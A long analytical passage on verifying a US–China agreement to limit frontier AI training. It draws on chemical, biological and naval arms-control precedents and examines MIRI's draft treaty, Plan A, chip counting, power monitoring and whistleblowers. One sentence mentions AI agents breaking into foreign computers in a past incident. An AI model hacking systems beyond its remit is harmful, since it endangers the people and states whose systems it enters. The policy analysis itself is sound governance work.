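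Once inside, the team works under managed access, a set of rules that protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the test doesn't reveal the rest of a company's recipe. It may also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

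Most of these rules would suit a data centre. Inspectors could choose racks at random, and a sealed computer that reports only whether declared work passed a check would serve the same purpose as the restricted sample. The duty to offer another explanation matters just as much, because without it a company could hide evidence by calling it a trade secret.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has ever requested a challenge inspection. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* points out that a request implies suspicion, and that the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has had time to clean up, a guilty government can claim that the inspection cleared it. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection.

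A pacing agreement could reduce this reluctance by making some visits automatic. If a data centre's power use differed by more than an agreed amount from what its declared work should need, inspectors would visit without any government having to accuse another. This wouldn't help with undeclared sites, because somebody would still have to tell inspectors where to look.

### What Syria kept

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. By January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but they could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

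Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to hold them responsible for several attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, four years after those attacks. Stronger penalties would have needed approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

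Inspectors learned much more after the Assad government fell in December 2024. More than 100 places may have been part of Syria's old chemical weapons programme. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the new government added a production plant, a nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites to Syria's declaration. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs.

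Verification can be difficult even when a government is willing to cooperate. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo, Syria, to see 75 suspicious gas cylinders, but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. OPCW members restored Syria's rights in July, although SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group, notes that 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June.

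Syria is a discouraging precedent for verifying compliance by states that intend to cheat. It took more than twelve years and a change of government to uncover weapons that Syria should have declared in 2013, whereas a frontier training run can finish in a month. But Syria is a poor guide to how verification works with states that don't intend to cheat. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the OPCW with resolving a range of lesser compliance failures through methods ranging from informal clarification to technical help.

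### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on them for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. The convention requires no declarations and gives nobody a right to inspect.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik,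 who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that the chemical convention was the wrong model. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a plant that makes them needs recognisable equipment, and failing to declare such a plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant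 sites, and said they changed too often for anyone to keep an accurate list.

The protocol would therefore have covered a small sample of sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Suppose governments declared a tenth of all relevant sites and inspectors visited a tenth of those each year. The average site would have a 1% chance of a visit each year, and a government could avoid visits entirely by using an undeclared site.

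The other main objection was that inspections could expose company secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. Mahley thought inspectors might infer such things no matter what a company covered up, and that covering things up might itself look suspicious. A competitor could also make a false accusation, which the company might have to reveal secrets to disprove. The American associations for drug and biotechnology companies weren't against all inspection, since they had supported the chemical convention.

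Mahley was probably right that the visits would seldom have caught a government cheating. Supporters of the protocol wanted only to make governments less sure that they could keep a weapons programme secret. Investigations of undeclared sites would have done this better than routine visits, though experience with the chemical convention suggests that members might never have asked for one.

Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have deadlocked even without the American decision, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. The convention still has no inspectors 25 years later.

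### Battleships that reported their own weight

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none could comfortably afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty capped total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the three largest navies gave up 771,000, 591,000 and 415,000 tons of ships.

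A government that laid down a replacement battleship had to tell the other powers the ship's dimensions, its weight and the date work began. Nobody had a right to check. The powers relied on naval attachés, the press and spies, which was enough to count battleships because each took years to build in a large shipyard.

Judging a ship's weight was much harder. The treaty used standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or spare water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018) notes that no ship was ever in that condition. The definition was fair to navies whose ships needed more fuel for longer voyages, but observers could not measure standard displacement directly.

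A rough calculation shows the difficulty. A cruiser 180 metres long and 20 metres wide might cover 2,500 square metres of water. Another 1,000 tonnes would push it down by

1,000 / (1.025 × 2,500) = 0.39 metres,

where 1.025 is the weight in tonnes of a cubic metre of seawater. Burning 2,000 tonnes of fuel would raise it by twice as much. From the quayside, a ship 10% over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers would look like an honest one with more fuel aboard.

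Several navies took advantage of this. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the dockyard found it was well over the limit. Britain apparently did not pursue the matter. Japan announced its Mogami cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they displaced around 11,000. Naval Gazing considers them probably the worst offenders. Their designers also made it possible to replace the 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones. Under a 1930 treaty, cruisers with 8-inch guns counted against a separate quota, which Japan had already filled. Japan replaced the guns soon after the limits lapsed.

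Competition also moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and to submarines, which it did not limit. The powers did stop nearly all battleship building, the most expensive part of the race, so Arms Control Wonk seems too harsh in calling the ten-year holiday a fiction because of this shift. But AI companies could make a similar shift, responding to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning.

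The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains why Japan had accepted the smaller fleet. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan, and moderates at home feared the cost of a race. So a country may agree to come second if it expects to fall further behind without a deal. China might reason in the same way, although Salib expects it to refuse. Japan's later governments saw the ratio as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits ended for everyone at the end of 1936.

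The next treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, had escalator clauses that let members exceed its limits if an outsider did (Naval Gazing, 2019). In 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan declined to say, and the three countries raised their own limit to 45,000. Japan was building the *Yamato*, at over 60,000 tons. Its rivals had underestimated the ship but had time to respond, because it wasn't ready until December 1941.

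An escalator clause would suit a pacing agreement because it lets the parties loosen a limit in steps without abandoning it. As in 1938, the parties could also treat a refusal to answer as grounds for relaxing the limit. They would have to respond much faster than the naval powers, though, which had seven years between Japan's notice and the first *Yamato*.

### Data centres and research on the same measures

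AI data centres are most like chemical plants, while AI research is closer to biology. The table compares both with the three older industries. The conversion times are rough estimates.

| | What an outsider can see | Number of sites | What inspection costs a firm | Time to switch to forbidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Recognisable equipment, and traces in samples | Roughly 5,000 declared | A few days of staff time and some risk to secrets | Weeks or months |
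| Biological laboratories | Little that sets weapons work apart | Thousands or tens of thousands in the US alone | Serious risk to secrets | Days or weeks |
| Warships | The hull, but not its exact weight | Dozens of large shipyards | Nothing, since nobody inspected | Months to change guns, years to build a ship |
| AI data centres | Buildings, power and cooling, but not the work | Hundreds to a few thousand large ones | Monitoring equipment and some risk to secrets | Minutes or hours |
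| AI research | Almost nothing | Anywhere with a few servers | Outsiders reading unpublished code | None |

A site with 100,000 H100s needs so much electricity that it is about as hard to hide as a big chemical plant, and failing to declare it would raise the suspicion that Mahley described. Smaller sites are easier to hide. But even if the world had ten million H100s in groups of 5,000, inspectors would have 2,000 sites to watch, fewer than the OPCW has on its list.

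Visits alone couldn't keep up with data centres. Inspecting each of the 2,000 sites every two weeks, often enough to interrupt a 29-day run, would take 52,000 inspections a year, 260 times as many as the OPCW carried out in industry in 2025. Even if the chips were all in groups of 100,000, the 100 sites would need 2,600 visits a year. Rare visits are enough for the chemical convention partly because converting a plant takes time and leaves evidence. Data centres can change use so quickly that they need equipment that stays in place and records continuously, with inspectors visiting mainly to check it.

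This makes inspection more expensive for AI companies than for chemical companies, but AI companies can also afford more. Cankaya's upper target for monitoring equipment is a tenth of the cost of the hardware, which would be a heavy burden for an ordinary factory. Frontier companies probably worry more about leaks than about cost. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies will accept that risk if they help to write the rules and their competitors face the same inspections.

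AI research presents the same difficulties that defeated the biological protocol. Many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than a single server, which could sit in almost any office or university. A list of all such places would be out of date before anyone finished it. Inspectors would have to read the code to know what the researchers were doing, and the code is often what the lab needs to keep secret. Researchers also wouldn't need to convert any equipment to switch from safety to capabilities work, since the same people and servers can do both on the same day.

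Inspection would therefore do little to verify a limit on research unless the research needed a lot of compute. Pasechnik revealed more about Biopreparat than any outside observer had, which supports Scher's preference for whistleblowers and intelligence work, but he did so some fifteen years after the program began. AI researchers change employers and talk to one another much more freely than Soviet scientists could, so a secret project at an American company would probably leak sooner, though one in a closed Chinese or American government laboratory might not.

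## Proposals for a US–China agreement with inspections

Two research groups have worked out in detail how the United States and China could slow AI together, and both plans put inspectors inside data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project followed in July 2026 with Plan A, a year-by-year scenario to 2040.

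### What the designs would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could add at most 10^23 operations of further training to an existing model. Switching to less precise numbers wouldn't help a company stay under the ceiling, because the draft counts operations in a standard format or in the one used, whichever gives the higher total.

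This ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the example run's 10^26, and lower than the 3 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in about seven hours, so approval has to come before the run starts. The draft also bans research into better training methods and AI chips, because the ceiling would otherwise have to keep falling.

The United States and China would each have a veto on the agreement's governing council. A technical body would run the agreement day to day. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would last only 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries could join, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that didn't. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

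MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance calls this approach "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to shut down AI development and then use it. Plan S, the strictest alternative to Plan A in the *AI 2040* series, would also shut everything down until people knew how to continue safely.

Plan A lets AI improve for longer. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s, then pauses at the level of human geniuses in the mid-2030s while researchers work on making it safe. The plan would hardly feel like a slowdown, since only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the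 mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules such an agreement would need. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their government and admit inspectors, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time.

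Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If the world had 10 million chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to finish the example run in 19 days. That may be tolerable while the monitored projects are still advancing, because they would have about 66 times as much compute as all the untracked chips combined. It becomes more dangerous during the pause, when a hidden project could catch up.

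Only the third of Amodei's steps involves China. In that step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei also argues that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. China will be hard to persuade to accept that if Salib is right that it won't accept permanent second place. The two governments might more easily agree on a limit that addresses a danger to both, such as the limit Amodei wants in American law on how fast AI can improve itself.

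| Design | Limit | Members | Inspectors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | No training above 10^24 operations, and no research that would undermine the ceiling | The US and China, then as many others as possible | American and Chinese teams, coordinated by a technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Plan A | Supervised progress, with a pause in the mid-2030s | The US and China | Inspectors at factories, buyers and data centres | Either country can halt the chips |
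| Amodei's plan | A limit on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, then authoritarian states if possible | Embedded evaluators in companies; governments would negotiate the rest | For governments to negotiate |

### Inspecting a declared data centre

Inspections under MIRI's draft would start with a declaration. Each country would have 120 days to list every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving its location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. It would update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have anything to declare. A group that size would need about two years to reach the draft's ceiling on training compute, even using faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

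Inspectors then count the chips and match them to the list. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If checking a server takes five minutes, ten inspectors would need 13 working days to check them all. Checking a random sample of 300 would take them less than three hours and would probably reveal missing chips if 1% of the servers had any missing. Tags, seals and cameras keep the count valid after the inspectors leave. The owner would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors had certified its destruction.

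The cables show which groups of chips have links fast enough to train together. Power use helps show whether the list is complete. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling can roughly double that, so 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. If the meters showed 180 megawatts, the extra 40 could power about 29,000 undeclared chips, which would finish the example run in a little over three months. A small discrepancy is harder to judge, because an extra three megawatts could easily come from cooling in hot weather but could also power about 2,000 chips.

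After the first visit, instruments would record power, heat and network traffic continuously, and inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work. Some inspectors might stay permanently, as two do at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved run from resident inspectors to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. This overstates the difficulty if inspectors only watch the machines, which look the same whatever they compute, but it is more reasonable if they can also read the records and question staff. If the monitors couldn't establish what the chips were doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch them off.

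Short-notice visits are meant to catch what routine inspections miss. Once the council called for one, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year.

The council in MIRI's proposal can act only by consensus, so China could block a visit to a Chinese site and the United States could block one to an American site, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention the host can't block a visit alone. This would make MIRI's version least useful against the two countries most able to cheat. A refusal would still be a warning sign, but an agreement would be much stronger if it gave each side a fixed number of visits that the other couldn't refuse.

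### What inspectors may not see

To check a limit on compute, inspectors need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how much power they use and whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time. Inspectors don't need to take away model weights, read customers' conversations or see plans for new products. The host could cover or disconnect anything else, as it can under the managed access rules for chemical plants.

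In MIRI's draft, inspectors could not remove storage devices or data from a training site. They would review code and data under supervision, and a log would record what they opened. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated instruments and fewer visits by foreigners. A government would not get access to another country's models unless the owner agreed.

Even so, Scher and colleagues ask for much more than a compute limit requires. For every run above 10^22 operations, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, and supply copies of the model on request. The draft also requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives. Read literally, this could entitle the Chinese government to OpenAI's training code, although other clauses protect trade secrets. Negotiators would have to settle which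 clause takes precedence. Cankaya's sealed machines would avoid part of the problem, because they report only whether the declared work passed.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need a large substation and transmission lines, and it would give off nearly all of its 140 megawatts as heat. Satellites can detect all three. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could detect the digging. A government might instead put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, which needs a comparable amount of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all the smelters.

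A site with 1,000 chips draws only about 1.4 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out among a city's larger office buildings and factories. A hundred such sites would use as much power as one site with 100,000 chips, but none would need its own transmission line.

Small sites matter more under a lower ceiling. One of them would need eight years to do the example run, but only 29 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. With a ceiling of 10^26, inspectors could therefore concentrate on big sites at first. But if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, after two years a small site could match the example run in 80 days.

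The table gives Scher and colleagues' ratings of methods one country could use to find another's chips. The ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them in a real search.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| Electricity records | Very useful | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful |
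| Chip sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and informants | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Sales records work for projects of any size, because even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a seller who kept records. They work less well for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Records might show that those chips are missing, but someone would still have to find them.

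Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for hidden sites. The two governments would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensors, and not to hide sites from them, as parties to earlier missile treaties did. Agencies could also question the people who build data centres, including the technicians who install the cooling.

Whistleblowers may be the best way to find small sites. MIRI's draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting a breach, and treats retaliation as a violation in itself. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum and help them travel. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but worried that it would look like paying citizens to betray their country.

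If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If fear or loyalty reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 39%. A government that chose its staff carefully and watched their families could reduce it further. Asylum matters a great deal under such a government, but only for people who can leave.

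The search would begin with the largest sites. Under MIRI's timetable, authorities would locate all groups of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most AI chips are in a few large data centres, so authorities would find the majority quickly. But a cheating government would have time to divide its chips into smaller groups, unless intelligence agencies had located them before the agreement began.

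### How soon inspectors could start

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. Their confidence varies widely between methods.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately, with access |
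| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure devices attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting |
| Identifying work from power use and similar signals | Difficult against a state, easier with temporary access to the code |
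| Rerunning work on computers both sides trust | "A tall order", because the computers must be secure |
| Testing another country's models | Basic versions soon, but existing chips may not resist a state |

The methods that inspectors could use immediately need the most access. Plan A allows one to two years to develop the missing technology. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the scenario moves too quickly from early prototypes to mutual inspections. He notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

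Some of this work has to be joint, since neither government will trust a device that only the other has examined. Chinese and Western researchers made a start in November with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides verification methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. According to the paper, finding practical arrangements will take more testing, as well as help from public authorities and industry.

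### Leaving the agreement and punishing a breach

MIRI's draft has no end date. A member could leave if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms treaties, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. At about $31,000 per H100, a fleet the size of OpenAI's would be worth roughly $53 billion. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to give up that much property to leave a treaty.

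Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, which would make leaving much easier. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice periods differ because Finke worries that members will be bound by the agreement while an outsider overtakes them, whereas Scher and colleagues worry more that a member will leave in order to race.

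A treaty also needs a way to end, or at least loosen, once AI is safe enough. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what had to be achieved before it could end. He wants any such condition to reflect the real risk, be clear enough that everyone can agree when it has been met, and leave governments some control. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its conclusions.

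Finke proposes a fixed term as a compromise. At the start, members would set up an organisation to work out the conditions for safely resuming development, and those conditions would apply when the term ended. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed term may be easier to sign than MIRI's halt, which could last decades. But companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last months preparing to race.

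Punishment is harder to design. Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation failed, the council could require more monitoring, take chips away or call for sanctions, but the United States or China could veto these measures if accused. Any member with credible evidence could also act alone by sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing chips or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. Members would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression.

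Scher and colleagues argue that making the threat explicit strengthens deterrence. That may work against a small country, but between two nuclear powers, the promise not to retaliate seems very unlikely to hold after the first strike, and both governments would know this when they signed. Plan A's halt command is less violent and works faster, but each government would have to accept that its rival could stop its AI industry during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.

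Salib proposes that the United States threaten China with trade restrictions to bring it into a mutual deal. Trade restrictions could also punish a breach, and governments can tighten them gradually and lift them later. But they take time to do damage, and a frontier run can finish in a month. They would deter cheating only if a party expected to lose more from them than it could gain from the model it trained by cheating.

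### Where the two governments stand

The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese government announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington issued no parallel statement. By mid-September, AI was at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the leaders to use that meeting to gain time for AI safety to catch up.

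The two governments can talk about safety much more easily than they can agree to slow down. The White House puts the American lead first, as its resistance in September showed. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States could still benefit from working with China on safety, without having to trust China, share its best models or slow its development.

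Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre that doesn't speak for the Chinese government, sees the two countries beginning to agree that AI safety is important. It mentions Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, as part of an emerging consensus in China. China also has more experience of regulating AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes four years of Chinese rules, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and says they didn't dramatically slow innovation. If Beijing wanted to impose a limit on Chinese companies, it would already have officials who know what those companies release. But registering a finished model doesn't show how much compute was used to train it, and it wouldn't reassure Washington that China had no secret state project.

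A channel for reporting AI incidents would require less of either side. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Its format would follow that of the talks in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

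An incident channel doesn't limit training or show what anyone's chips are doing. MIRI's suggested path includes a step closer to verification, in which each government would notify the other before starting a large training run. They could begin this before inspectors had any access. Over several years, each could compare the other's notices with satellite images, power use and the models companies released to learn how honest the other had been.

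### Whether a state would let inspectors in

The most serious objection to all these plans is that neither government would let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable computing sites. A data centre that trains frontier models may also hold military work, and an inspector could learn where to aim a cyberattack or a missile. Friedman adds that verification would still require trust, contrary to what Plan A's supporters hope. The two governments would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy.

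Inspectors can gather useful evidence without entering the most secret rooms. They can measure a building's power from outside and count the chips going in, much as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. This could show how much compute a secret site has, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the site uses that compute. It would therefore be enough only if the site had too little compute to break the agreement.

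Each government could keep a few sites closed to inspectors, with a strict limit on their combined computing power. If training runs were capped at 10^26 operations, exempting 5,000 H100s might be acceptable, because they would need 19 months to reach the cap. They would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 in six days. Lowering the cap would prevent more training, but it would also require inspections at the sites governments most want to keep closed.

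The two governments could open the larger commercial sites first. OpenAI's and Alibaba's data centres already admit contractors and suppliers, and much of their work is serving customers. But neither government could rely on those inspections if the other had a closed military site with 100,000 chips, so the agreement would have to include the limit on secret sites from the beginning.

Governments may also accept more intrusion if they become more afraid. Finke attributes nuclear inspectors' unprecedented powers to a strong belief that nuclear war would be intolerable. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which two governments could agree on without trusting each other. A scenario by josefely illustrating a verified slowdown begins after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to change minds.

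At present the objection is probably right about the most sensitive sites, since neither government has shown that it fears AI more than it fears the other. An accident could change that within days, but it wouldn't speed up the technical methods that take longer to develop. The two governments would have to start by counting chips and setting up cameras, and they might have to switch off any site whose work the inspectors couldn't check.
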